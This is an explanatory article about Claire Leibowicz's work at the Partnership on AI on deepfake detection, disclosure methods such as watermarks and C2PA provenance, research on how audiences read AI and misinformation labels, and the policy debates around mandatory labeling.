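# Claire Leibowicz on Synthetic Media Governance and AI Disclosure

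## Who is Claire Leibowicz, and why did her work turn from detecting deepfakes to disclosing them?

Claire Leibowicz specializes in AI governance. Her subject is trust in pictures, video and sound now that software can produce convincing recordings of events that never happened. She heads the AI and Media Integrity program at the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit that brings technology companies, newsrooms, researchers and civil society groups together to write voluntary guidance. She has worked there since PAI began, and according to the Copyright Society's profile *Claire Leibowicz*, she worked to develop and lead all of its program areas, including AI safety and the future of work, before launching the one on media. In 2025 PAI widened the media work into a program on AI and human connection, but its *Our Team* page still listed her old title in May 2026.

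Leibowicz was interested in trust before deepfakes existed. As a Harvard undergraduate, she researched how adolescents make trust judgments on social networks, according to Digitally Connected's *Claire Leibowicz*. She earned a degree in psychology and computer science, then went on to a master's at Oxford, where she wrote her thesis on smartphone photography in museums. She has been a part-time doctoral student at Oxford since 2021, studying what truth and authenticity mean in the digital era, according to Oxford Internet Institute's *Claire Leibowicz*.

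Representatives of technology companies, civil society organizations and universities founded the Partnership on AI (PAI). Its original multi-year grants came from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, according to PAI's *Transparency and Governance*, and it now receives both corporate and philanthropic money. PAI treats its primary corporate funding as general operating support so that a company cannot steer a program by paying for it. This rule limits influence over particular projects, but PAI still depends on the companies as a group. PAI's team page listed eighteen directors, nine of them from companies. Several of those companies, including Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, build the tools or run the platforms that Leibowicz's program advises on.

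The program covers more than fakes. ISOJ's *Claire Leibowicz*, a biography from a 2025 journalism conference, lists the sustainability of local news among her concerns. PAI has also published a ten-step guide for newsrooms on choosing, buying and using AI tools.

### From the tool to the feed

Synthetic media is images, audio or video generated or significantly modified, usually with AI, that often pass for a recording. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Much synthetic media is harmless, including satire and art, so a blanket ban would make little sense. Many policies instead call for disclosure, which is a signal that AI was used to make the content. Direct disclosure is a signal the audience can see or hear, such as a label or caption. Indirect disclosure is a signal meant for machines that the audience does not perceive.

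Companies used different words for these methods, so Leibowicz and her colleague Christian Cardona tried to standardize the terms in Partnership on AI's *Building a Glossary for Synthetic Media Transparency Methods*, which drew on seven workshops with 18 organizations. In their usage, a watermark is a change to the content itself. It can be visible or, like Google's SynthID, invisible and readable only with a matching detector. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a file and stores in a database to recognize the file later, without adding anything to the file. Metadata is information attached to the file, and signed metadata includes a cryptographic signature that shows who vouched for the information and whether anyone has altered it since.

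The best-known standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Provenance is the record of where a file came from and how it changed. Companies that show "Content Credentials" on an image are using C2PA. A valid signature establishes who signed the record and that it is intact, but not whether the picture represents the facts fairly.

When someone asks a commercial image generator for a photograph of a flooded street, the model can embed an invisible watermark in the pixels as it generates the image. The tool can then attach a signed C2PA record stating that AI made the image, and the company can log a fingerprint. The file then has about as much indirect disclosure as it will ever have.

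Then a friend takes a screenshot and crops it. This creates a new file without the original's signed record. An exact fingerprint no longer matches, because any change breaks it, but a perceptual fingerprint may still match because it tolerates small changes. The watermark is more likely to survive because it is in the pixels.

When the friend posts the picture, the platform's software may look for a C2PA record if the company has built a reader for it, for the watermark if the company has the right detector, or for a matching fingerprint if it has access to the database. The software may also resize and recompress the image, which can strip out any remaining metadata. Even if a check finds something, the company must still decide whether to put a label under the picture, and that label is the only part of the process that a person scrolling past will see.

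If no signal has survived, or the maker never added one, the platform can still examine the image for traces left accidentally when it was generated. PAI calls this synthetic media detection, and Leibowicz's work on deepfakes started with it.

### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

In September 2019, Facebook, Microsoft, PAI and academics from eight universities launched the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest with $1 million in prizes to build software that could recognize deepfake videos. PAI handled governance and set up a steering committee of nine experts. Three came from technology companies (Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon) and three from news organizations (The New York Times, the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada). The others represented the human rights group WITNESS, the XPRIZE foundation, and First Draft, a nonprofit that worked against misinformation. According to Partnership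 on AI's *On AI & Media Integrity*, the committee helped shape the scoring, the leaderboard, the entry requirements and the terms of access to the resulting models. Access was a difficult issue because forgers might also obtain any detector available to fact-checkers.

In March 2020, *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Leibowicz, 2020) argued that journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups outside the largest companies need better access to detection tools, but that adversaries should have none. According to Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), the report recommended datasets that resemble what circulates online, scoring that reflects how rare fakes are, and using part of the prize money to reward better design, with explanations that non-technical users could follow. Under its proposal for access, trusted parties would get the code immediately and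 researchers would publish their papers, but the code would not become public until six to twelve months later.

Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) describe the contest's dataset in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*. It included footage of 3,426 paid actors who had agreed to have their faces manipulated. The training set had about 119,000 ten-second clips, 100,000 of them fake. Entrants could check their progress against a public test set of 4,000 clips, but the organizers awarded prizes based on a hidden set of 10,000, half fake and half real. Half of the hidden clips came from the internet, and the rest showed people who did not appear in the training data.

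The best model reached 82.56 percent accuracy on the public set. On the hidden set, where guessing would give 50 percent, the winning model, by Selim Seferbekov, reached 65.18 percent, according to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020). None of the 2,114 participants reached 70 percent, and the model that had led the public leaderboard dropped to about 57 percent and 905th place. Nobody had made the internet clips to defeat these detectors, so accuracy seems to have fallen mostly because the models had learned patterns specific to their training data and the clips were unfamiliar.

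Some of the scores were more encouraging. At a threshold that caught only a tenth of the fakes among the internet clips, 98 percent of the clips Seferbekov's model flagged were fake, but this fell to about 54 percent at a threshold that caught nine fakes in ten. A tool like that can help an investigator examine a video they already suspect, or help a platform decide which videos a human should review first.

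A deepfake detector cannot police a platform by itself because deepfakes are so rare. Dolhansky and colleagues say there may be fewer than one per million videos in real traffic. They therefore propose a weighted precision, TP / (TP + αFP), where TP is the number of fakes correctly flagged, FP is the number of real videos wrongly flagged, and α is the number of real videos per fake in traffic divided by the same number in the test set. A detector that was right 99 percent of the time on both fakes and real videos would be far better than any in the contest. In a balanced test of 10,000 clips, it would flag 4,950 fakes and 50 real videos, so 99 percent of its flags would be correct. With α at one million, only about one flag in 10,000 would be correct.

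Leibowicz soon began to look beyond detection. In May 2020 PAI gathered around 40 people from journalism, fact-checking, human rights work and technology to discuss detection tools, and she, Jonathan Stray and Emily Saltz wrote up the discussion in PAI's *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools*. They observed that most malicious manipulation at the time used much simpler techniques than AI, and that a false caption can make a genuine image misleading. Estimating the probability that software altered a video doesn't establish whether the video deceives anyone. Participants agreed that a verified copy of the unmodified original would clearly help. This was a request for provenance, made before OpenAI released its first image generator, DALL-E, in 2021.

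### The detection dilemma

*The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) addresses the question of access. The dilemma is that the more accessible a detector becomes, the more easily people can get around it. Leibowicz and her co-authors consulted ten people: three from research and development at global media organizations, two machine learning researchers, three from product or policy teams at large technology companies, and two experts on human rights and misinformation. The group met for three one-hour workshops and had three weeks to comment on the early ideas.

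The reason lies partly in how generators are trained. A common method pits the generator against a second network that tries to distinguish its output from real material, and each improves by competing with the other. A good public detector can take the second network's role, so publishing one may help people train generators that make better fakes. Even using a detector can reveal information, because someone whose video is labeled as soon as they upload it learns which video was caught.

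How much this matters depends on what the detection is for. Leibowicz and colleagues list six contexts for detection, though they count seven in the text. The list starts with a few top forensic experts studying a video that could alter millions of lives, moves through journalists' investigations and platform-wide screening, and ends with tools for the general public. Exposure increases along the list, and they distinguish five levels of it.

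| Level of exposure | What outsiders can do | Consequence, according to Leibowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published, trained model | Run and study the detector | Determined adversaries can hide what it looks for |
| Open queries | Test as much material as they like | Determined adversaries eventually get past it |
| Published design without training | Rebuild it, given data and computing power | Evasion may take much more effort |
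| Controlled access | Use it only after vetting, within limits | Trusted parties can share results at little cost |
| Private use | Nothing; they may not know it exists | Hardest to evade, but still poor on unfamiliar kinds of fake |

They conclude that no approach is best, and recommend what they call "goldilocks exposure", which is neither fully open nor fully closed. A few trusted organizations would hold the strongest detectors and use them sparingly. Civil society groups would vet journalists and others for access to weaker versions. A potentially harmful item could then be escalated for checking with stronger detectors.

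Many computer security researchers would object that secrecy is a poor defense and that systems get stronger when outsiders publish their flaws. Leibowicz and colleagues answer that fraud prevention has often relied on a period of obscurity. They also grant that too much secrecy would slow research and leave most defenders without the latest advances, and that restricting access could shut out poorer countries. Their work doesn't settle the disagreement, because it relied on expert judgment and invented personas and did not measure how much longer a detector stays effective when access is restricted.

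### Why disclosure looked more promising

Restricting access to a detector does not fix the weakness that the 2020 contest exposed, because even a secret detector does badly on kinds of fakes it was not trained on. Contest scores have since risen, and Biometric Update reported 97 percent accuracy for the winner of the image track in a 2024 competition. But in their review *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) still call performance across different generators the field's central open challenge. They add that compression and re-encoding, which platforms apply routinely, alter the traces that detectors depend on. AlphaGalileo's *Fairness or folly?*, on a global competition to detect AI-made faces, also warns that biased detectors could add to the harm and that current evaluation methods can be gamed.

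Disclosure avoids much of this because it replaces guessing with a search for a known signal. Leibowicz and colleagues argued in the 2021 paper, under the heading "Play offense", that a signature a toolmaker adds on purpose is far easier to find than an accidental flaw, and that a platform can act on it automatically with more confidence. The signature also works when a fake looks real. This was important to them because they expected the search for visual flaws to end once synthetic video became indistinguishable from real video. App stores could spread the practice by requiring it of the apps they carry.

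They acknowledged that this would catch a teenager or a small-time propagandist who relies on consumer apps, but not a state with its own engineers. In its later glossary, Partnership on AI concedes the same limit for every signal that someone has to add deliberately, and it keeps detection on its list of methods. So Leibowicz's work shifted its emphasis from detection to disclosure. By February 2023 that shift had reached PAI's voluntary guidance for the industry, in which Partnership on AI (2023) asked the builders of synthetic media tools to provide direct or indirect means of disclosure. When a tool adds no signal to a file, journalists and platforms still have to rely on detectors, context and their own judgment.

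## What did her research find about how people read labels?

In *Partnership on AI & First Draft Begin Investigating Labels for Manipulated Media*, Leibowicz and Wardle (2020) announced a project on whether platforms should label manipulated media and how audiences would understand the labels. Claire Wardle worked at First Draft, a nonprofit that was also on the detection contest's committee. Over the following year, they and Emily Saltz, a researcher at PAI, produced design principles, an interview and diary study, and a national survey. Most of this work concerned misinformation labels, such as Facebook's "False Information", rather than labels for AI-generated content.

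### The 2020 principles

Partnership on AI's *It matters how platforms label manipulated media* (June 2020), by Saltz, Shane and colleagues, presents twelve principles drawn from earlier research and interviews with industry experts. Several deal with attention. A correction works best when people notice it at the same moment as the false picture, so the label should be at least as noticeable as the picture. But a prominent label can also draw attention to a fake that people would have scrolled past, and a cover over the image can tempt them to click. Platforms could compromise by animating the label only when someone lingers on the post. If a picture threatens someone's physical safety, removing it or showing it to fewer people may be better than labeling it, because even a brief look leaves a trace in memory.

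Repeating a false claim makes it more familiar, and familiar claims seem truer, so under the principles, platforms' labels should state what really happened and show accurate pictures of it. They should also point out exactly where an image was altered. In one experiment that Saltz and her co-authors cite, people recognized only 60 percent of doctored photos and located the alteration only 45 percent of the time. Other principles are meant to prevent resentment through non-confrontational wording, corrections from sources the reader already trusts, and a quick way to contest a label.

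Posts without labels are the hardest problem. Fact-checkers can review only a fraction of what people post, and readers may assume that anything unlabeled has passed a check. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. Saltz and colleagues ask what would happen if platforms marked unreviewed posts "unchecked", but they have no evidence on whether that would help. They also acknowledge that much of the underlying research was done in artificial settings and that some findings conflict, so the principles are closer to hypotheses than to tested rules.

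### Interviews and diaries

In *Encounters with Visual Misinformation and Labels Across Platforms* (2020), Saltz, Leibowicz and Wardle studied how people react to labels, including those in their own feeds. The study appeared in 2021 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The researchers interviewed 15 Americans for an hour each and showed them labels from Instagram, Reddit and Twitter on the same doctored photo of a shark on a highway. Another 23 people then took part in an 11-day diary study. For seven of those days, they logged screenshots and recorded videos of themselves whenever an image or video provoked a strong reaction or carried a platform's label.

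The researchers wanted people who were likely to encounter misinformation, so they recruited 38 participants who all said they used at least one source from an index of unreliable news sites. The interview group had eight Republicans, four Democrats and three independents. The diary group was more balanced, with eight Republicans, eight Democrats and seven others. The diary participants logged 121 posts, but only 14 had labels, even though the researchers had recruited people who remembered seeing labels before.

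Eight of the 15 interviewees thought platforms had a responsibility to be clear about what was true or false, and some wanted stronger labels for more harmful fakes. The other seven considered labeling judgmental and paternalistic. One did not want Instagram and Twitter "to be the police", and another was offended that Instagram would cover the shark photo, as if people could not judge it for themselves. According to Partnership on AI's *Labeling Misinformation Isn't Enough. Here's What Platforms Need to Do Next*, almost half of the participants reacted to labels with skepticism or outrage, and all who did were Republicans or independents.

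One participant said Facebook had labeled a meme that was obviously a joke, and then a false post she had shared to show others why they should check facts. She deleted both and trusted the labels less afterwards. Another participant, a Republican, belonged to a Facebook group called "Partly False Information", whose members mocked the labels. When he saw a label on a misleading post about COVID-19 deaths, he took it as more evidence that fact-checkers were exaggerating the disease.

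People could also misunderstand a label's wording. In *Why watermarking AI-generated content won't guarantee trust online* (MIT Technology Review, 2023), Leibowicz recalls a participant in her 2021 research who took Twitter's "manipulated media" label on a video to mean that "the media" was manipulating him. Twitter meant that someone had edited the video. This is a single anecdote, but the phrase allows both readings, and someone who already distrusts news organizations may find his more natural.

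When the researchers asked which tactics did the most harm, 13 of the 23 participants mentioned cropping, ten mentioned selective video editing, and nine mentioned photoshopped images or deepfakes. But the problems they logged in their diaries were more often about framing. Nine people encountered media in a misleading context, and eight encountered media they considered accurate but that others had dismissed as false. A label describing how someone edited a picture would not help much with either problem.

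Saltz and colleagues chose these 38 Americans for their exposure to unreliable sites, so the participants' answers cannot show how common such reactions are. The researchers also say their sample was too small to establish whether labels strengthened false beliefs.

### The national survey

Saltz, Barari and colleagues surveyed 1,207 Americans in March 2021 to find out how widespread these attitudes were. They reported the results in *Misinformation interventions are common, divisive, and poorly understood* (2021). Leibowicz and Wardle were again co-authors, and PAI funded the work. The survey covered labels, removal and downranking (showing a post to fewer people).

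About 49 percent of respondents had seen a credibility label since the 2020 election. More than 40 percent mistakenly believed that platforms checked most or all content, and 17.5 percent did not know how much they checked. The implied truth effect would arise because someone who thinks platforms check nearly everything has good reason to trust an unlabeled post.

The researchers combined answers to several questions into an index, so the survey does not give a single percentage for approval. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was about one standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers are spread around the average. Strong Democrats scored close to the maximum, while independents were closer to Republicans. Republicans opposed labels, downranking and removal about equally, so they seem to object to platforms intervening at all.

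Distrust was common in both parties. When asked about labels they had found inappropriate, 59 percent of Strong Republicans blamed biased judgment, compared with 43 percent of Strong Democrats. In nearly every group, more people blamed bias than honest mistakes by humans or algorithms.

Party only partly explained support for interventions. In both parties, people with more trust in institutions were more supportive, and this trust was only weakly correlated with being a Democrat (0.14). Democrats and Republicans also agreed that independent fact-checkers and credentialed experts were the best people to make these decisions, and elected officials the worst. People who had seen labels they considered appropriate were more supportive too, but they may have judged those labels favorably because they already approved of labeling.

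The respondents came from an opt-in online panel, and the researchers questioned them only months after a bitter election. Only 52 percent passed the second of two attention checks, although excluding those who failed did not change the results. A more basic limitation is that the survey measured attitudes, and only an experiment can show whether a label works. As Saltz, Barari and colleagues point out, someone can dislike a label that still works.

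### From misinformation labels to AI labels

In a 2021 article, *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, Shane, Saltz and Leibowicz considered when an AI label might confuse people more than no label. They worried about an "implied un-manipulated effect", in which labeling some synthetic media makes everything else look genuine. They also warned that someone could put a deepfake label on a real video, and that precise-looking detector scores could create false confidence. They raised these as questions and did not test them.

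A "False" label is a judgment about a claim, while an "AI-generated" label describes only how someone made the content. The earlier findings therefore apply to AI labels only to the extent that people read both kinds similarly. Recent experiments suggest they often do, at least with images.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one post containing a misleading AI-generated image, with no label or one of several labels. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim. In the first experiment, "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27 standard deviations and "False" by 0.23. "AI-Generated" reduced it by 0.14, so people were drawing conclusions about truth from a label that mentioned only AI.

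What participants said they would do changed less. In the same experiment, "AI-Generated" reduced stated willingness to share the post by only 0.04 standard deviations, a statistically insignificant change, and had no clear effect on liking or commenting. The other three labels did reduce sharing and liking. This difference matters if a platform hopes that disclosing AI will also slow the spread of fakes. The evidence on engagement is mixed, however. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on how platforms label AI content, cites two 2026 studies in which labeled content received less engagement, and notes that this could discourage people from disclosing their use of AI.

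Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading images, so any fall in belief looked like an improvement. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, also tested true claims and images made without AI. They showed 24 posts each to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. A control group saw no labels, another group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a further group saw incorrect labeling on a third of the posts. The table compares those who saw labels with the control group.

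| Image | Claim | Effect of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Made with AI | False | More people correctly rejected the claim |
| Made with AI | True | Fewer people correctly believed the claim |
| Made without AI | False | Fewer people correctly rejected the claim |
| Made without AI | True | No detectable change |

People rejected false claims with AI images slightly more often when the image had a label (84.9 percent of the time) than when it did not (82.1 percent). To measure how well people distinguished true claims from false ones overall, the researchers calculated d′ = z(H) − z(FA), where H is the share of true claims a person believed, FA is the share of false claims they believed, and z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. A score of zero means the person could not tell the two apart. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so labels made people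 slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

That difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), and the experiment used equal numbers of each kind of post, unlike a real feed. The researchers also wrote true captions for some AI images because they could not find enough real examples. The pattern in the table is stronger evidence than the overall score, and it supports the earlier concern about unlabeled posts. People can mislead others without AI by putting a false caption on an old photograph, and labeling other images as AI-generated may make that photograph more convincing.

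Höltervennhoff and colleagues also found suspicion of whoever applies the label, though in a milder form. In their focus groups with 18 people, many liked the idea of AI labels, but half worried about the power that labeling would give a platform or authority. In *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* (2024), Leibowicz likewise argues that people often judge a label by who applied it. A label's design also affects trust. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) compared ten label designs and found that all of them led people to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, but that people trusted some designs more than others.

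Results for text are less consistent. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels made text seem less accurate but had limited effects otherwise, and that the drop was smaller when researchers first drew attention to the use of AI in writing. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), however, cites a 2024 experiment by Li and Yang that found no significant effect on perceived accuracy or credibility. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* describes another experiment, in which 92 percent of participants believed the label saying who or what had written a policy message, but an AI label did not make the message less persuasive.

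With video, people may believe a warning and still be influenced by what they saw. Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, report that deepfakes still affect viewers who have been warned. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, fact-checks made people less likely to believe that deepfakes of politicians were real, but did not repair the damage to the politicians' reputations. Most of the negative feeling had faded by the end of the week.

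## Why does she say watermarks and AI labels are not enough, and what would she add?

In July 2023 the White House announced that seven prominent AI companies had promised to develop "robust technical measures", including watermarking, that would tell people when AI had made what they were seeing or hearing. Leibowicz responded the next month in MIT Technology Review. She supports disclosure and called watermarks a good start, but she thought the companies and the government had not worked out what the promise meant or what it would achieve.

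She opens with an AI-generated picture from May 2023 that appeared to show the Pentagon on fire. It led to a dip in financial markets before officials, journalists or platforms could act. If the file had carried a signal that it was AI-generated, platforms might have labeled it or reduced its distribution sooner. Leibowicz is less sure that a watermark would have helped people who saw it on Twitter.

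Part of the problem is that people use "watermark" to mean the visible "Getty Images" text on a stock photo, an invisible signal in the pixels, or disclosure in general. The White House commitments also described provenance based on cryptographic signatures, which the press often called watermarking. These methods fail in different ways, so a policy that calls for "watermarking" without specifying the kind lets each company choose its own and makes the results hard to compare.

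### The six questions

Leibowicz proposes six questions for judging any disclosure method, starting with whether people can tamper with it. She says that removing or altering visible and invisible marks is possible but difficult, though it can be easy with open-source models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* (2024) notes that removing the watermark from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, took little more than disabling one line of code. A propagandist can also add a fake watermark to a photo of a real event so that software identifies it as AI-generated. Ordinary edits can also cause detection to fail. Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped, according to a review of detectors by the broadcasters' association EBU (2026).

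Leibowicz also asks whether watermarks last equally well in every medium. Invisible signals are much easier to disrupt in text than in pictures or sound. She noticed that the White House summary of the companies' commitments implied watermarks for all AI content, while the full text covered only audiovisual material. Google and Anthropic have since begun watermarking text, according to the think tank CEPA. Their models are slightly more likely to use certain words where several would fit, which over a long passage creates a pattern that software can detect. But the pattern cannot show whether the model wrote the argument or only corrected the grammar.

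Invisible signals also raise the question of who should be able to read them. This is the same dilemma as with access to deepfake detectors, with the added worry that large AI companies could become the gatekeepers of what counts as real. Lawmakers have largely chosen openness. Since 2 August 2026, both California and the European Union have required makers of generative AI to offer public detection. WITNESS and the publication Indicator examined thirteen companies with enough traffic to fall under the California law for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the other six, only one company's detector recognized every test image from its own tool.

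On privacy, Leibowicz draws on work by WITNESS. If a photograph of police abuse carries identifying information wherever it goes, an authoritarian government can use that information to find the photographer. Even the suspicion of this could stop people from recording abuses. The European Commission (2026) addresses this concern in guidelines published in July, recommending that marks cover how the content was made and that companies not process information about its creator to mark it.

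The fifth question is whether visible labels help audiences understand what AI did. Her own research had given her reasons to doubt it, and she complained that much of the other research was done inside large technology companies and covered narrow settings such as elections. Digital Watch's *Information Quality and Integrity* (2026) also cites a research review by Pascal Schneiders, which found that people notice labels selectively and that labels can lose their effect over time.

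Leibowicz says perhaps the thorniest question is whether labels on AI content could reduce trust in real content. An iPhone's portrait mode uses AI, so a rule that covers every use of AI would put labels on ordinary snapshots. Platforms like to describe how someone made a picture because they then don't have to judge whether its claim is true. But audiences mostly care whether the claim is true, and Leibowicz wants researchers to test how well the way a picture was made indicates that.

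She concludes that none of this should be "an excuse for inaction". She wants companies and policymakers to agree on definitions and on how to weigh the trade-offs. This is a modest conclusion, and she does not say in the essay how good a disclosure method would have to be before it should be required.

### Two kinds of doubt

The sixth question combines two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that liars gain an advantage, called the liar's dividend, when real evidence can pass for fake because everyone knows fakes are common. In *Synthetic Media Policy*, their account of an expert roundtable in Washington, Goodman, Williams and Hendrix (2025) trace the term to the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron. This advantage exists even if no platform labels anything. The second claim is that labeling everything may itself create doubt. Leibowicz connects the two when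 she writes that a premature push to label all generated content could bring about the liar's dividend.

The two claims call for different responses. A signed history makes it easier to answer a politician who dismisses a genuine recording, which is an argument for more provenance. If labels make people doubt genuine content, platforms should use fewer of them. The evidence for this second claim is also weaker. The experiment by Höltervennhoff and her co-authors did not detect that labels increased doubt about true claims shown with ordinary photographs, though a single session cannot show what years of labels would do.

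Unreliable detectors may help liars more directly. In spring 2026, NewsGuard (2026) ran 15 authentic photographs related to the U.S.-Iran war through five commercial detectors. Two detectors made no mistakes, but another called six of the photographs AI-generated. Anyone who wanted to deny what those six showed could have cited that result.

Leibowicz took her examples of both fakery and false doubt from the 2024 US presidential campaign. In July, President Biden announced his withdrawal in a letter posted on X, and conspiracy theories spread about whether the signature was real. The next day, a deepfake of Biden cursing about his opponents circulated with a false PBS NewsHour label. Leibowicz said AI had made such fakes easy to produce and had also made it more plausible to dismiss real material. The letter is an imperfect example of the second point, since people could forge signatures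 long before AI. PBS helped clear up confusion about the deepfake by saying publicly that it did not condone such alterations. This kind of help from an institution people recognized is close to what Leibowicz later recommended.

AI did less damage to the 2024 U.S. election than many had feared. The day before the vote, Partnership on AI's *What Role Did AI Play in the 2024 U.S. Election?* (2024) listed cases including a robocall that imitated Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay home, but said the overall impact may have been minimal. R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* found no evidence that deepfakes had meaningfully affected the results, and said public confidence in the election process rebounded strongly. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, agree that the predicted catastrophe did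 not happen, but think the data are too limited for firm conclusions. These findings weaken any claim that the danger was already acute in 2024, though Leibowicz's argument does not depend on AI having swung an election.

### One altered word

In her September 2024 essay, Leibowicz criticized sorting content by asking "Is it AI or not". Meta had just run into the difficulty with its "Made with AI" label, announced in April 2024 for photos created with AI tools. Photographers and other users found the label on pictures in which they had used AI only for something small, such as extending a background, and objected to what looked like a punishment. Meta changed the wording to "AI Info" and suggested it would consider how much AI editing a picture contained. Leibowicz praises Meta for adopting C2PA, but she thinks the adoption probably made the episode possible, because Meta could now read signals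 that it had no good way to explain.

She does not think the amount of editing is the right test either. Her example is a version of the fake PBS video in which AI generates only one word, a profanity.

Suppose a minister says "We will not cut pensions" in a ten-minute speech, and someone uses a cloned voice to change "not" to "now". The new word lasts about a third of a second, or 0.05 percent of the recording. Suppose also that a broadcaster runs the original speech through AI noise reduction, which changes nearly all of the sound but keeps the meaning. The table compares what viewers of each version would learn if both editors used tools that add signed metadata and the platform displayed it. The table's 10 percent threshold is only for illustration.

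| Signal | "Not" changed to "now" | Noise removed throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | An AI tool edited an earlier recording | An AI tool edited an earlier recording |
| "AI or not" label | AI | AI |
| Label if AI altered over 10 percent | No label | AI |

The threshold gives the wrong result in both cases, and the simple label treats them alike. Signed metadata is the most useful of the three because it can list the source material and tools that went into a file. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes a way to recover a stripped record, using a watermark that points to a stored copy. A journalist with the record might find the original speech and compare it with the file. Someone scrolling past probably would not, and a forger can choose a tool that adds no record. Detectors are a poor fallback here. In tests reported in The New York Times'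 *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), most missed AI alterations to real images.

The two recordings differ in whether the edit changed the meaning. EU law has moved toward that test. Under the European Commission's guidelines, AI companies don't have to mark noise reduction that doesn't change the meaning, but they must mark realistic speech in a specific person's voice. The EU also has an optional icon for real material that AI has partly modified into a deepfake, according to the law firm Philip Lee. The icon would suit the minister's altered speech, but it would not by itself show which word was false.

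The drawback of a test based on meaning is that someone has to apply it. Policymakers favor technical labels because they do not want a few platforms deciding what is misleading, and Leibowicz concedes that this reason is sensible. She does not want that either, and in her remedies she mostly tries to give the judgment to someone else.

### What she would add

She first asks companies to share what they know about how labels affect people. At a workshop that PAI held with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in March 2024, some industry participants said that most labels they had tested did more harm than good and made people distrust accurate content. Outside researchers rarely see such results. Leibowicz proposes a shared collection, comparable to the AI Incident Database, and says voluntary commitments will not be enough to make sharing widespread. The main weakness of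 her proposal is that an incident database gathers cases, whereas finding out whether a label works requires comparing people who saw it with similar people who did not. Companies could also publish the flattering cases and withhold the rest. A useful rule would have to specify the experiments and require companies to share unfavorable results too.

Her second proposal is for organizations that people already trust, such as libraries, to teach media and AI literacy, with technology companies in a supporting role. People could learn that an AI label does not mean "false" and that an unlabeled picture may still be fake. Several participants at the Washington roundtable similarly said that people trust content mainly because of its source. But libraries can teach only the people who use them, and a fake can do damage within hours, as the Pentagon picture did. Teaching suspicion could also make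 people doubt accurate reporting, so a good program would have to measure whether its students get better at telling true from false, not just whether they reject more fakes.

Leibowicz also wants platforms to explore labels written by their users. Her main example is Community Notes on X, which let over 100,000 contributors add context to posts at the time she wrote. A note appears only if enough raters from different sides of the political spectrum agree on it. Contributors could write "he said 'not', and here is the original", a correction that no automatic AI label can make. She cites some evidence that the notes are accurate on health and science. She also mentions TrustNet, an MIT project that lets people see accuracy judgments from sources they choose to trust.

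The agreement rule in Community Notes stops one faction from controlling the labels. Its main weakness is that a note is least likely to appear where the two sides disagree most, as they often do over political deepfakes. Waiting for agreement also takes time. TrustNet avoids the wait, but a person who trusts only partisan sources will see only those sources' verdicts.

Finally, Leibowicz wanted ways for users to show that they are real without giving up privacy or anonymity, because she expected AI agents to become hard to distinguish from people online. She was one of many co-authors of a 2024 paper on personhood credentials, which would let someone prove to a website that they are a person without revealing which person. This could make it harder to run thousands of false accounts, but it would do little about deepfakes posted by real people, such as her own example of the fake Biden video,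 which the operator of a meme account posted. Whoever issues the credentials could also shut people out, and holders might sell or lend them.

### Promises, audits and laws

Some of her critics' best evidence for mandatory marking comes from platforms' poor record of keeping voluntary promises. In autumn 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five large platforms that had promised to label such content, and the platforms correctly labeled 169 of them. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own tools. Leibowicz told Indicator that companies should identify any real technical obstacles so that others could help, and should "not use complexity as a shield for inaction".

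Results had improved somewhat by March 2026, when Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* described a second audit of more than 200 items. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. Labels may also be hard to see. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found that Instagram showed none on its desktop site and often hid them behind a second click in the app.

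David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that the March results show the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". He said labeling depends on coordination that the platforms seem unwilling or unable to provide. Platforms also have a commercial reason to hold back, because one that labels carefully may annoy its users, as Meta did, while a rival that labels nothing avoids the complaints. A legal duty to label removes that advantage, and it can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop every forger. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that watermarks add friction for average users and so probably reduce the volume of manipulative content.

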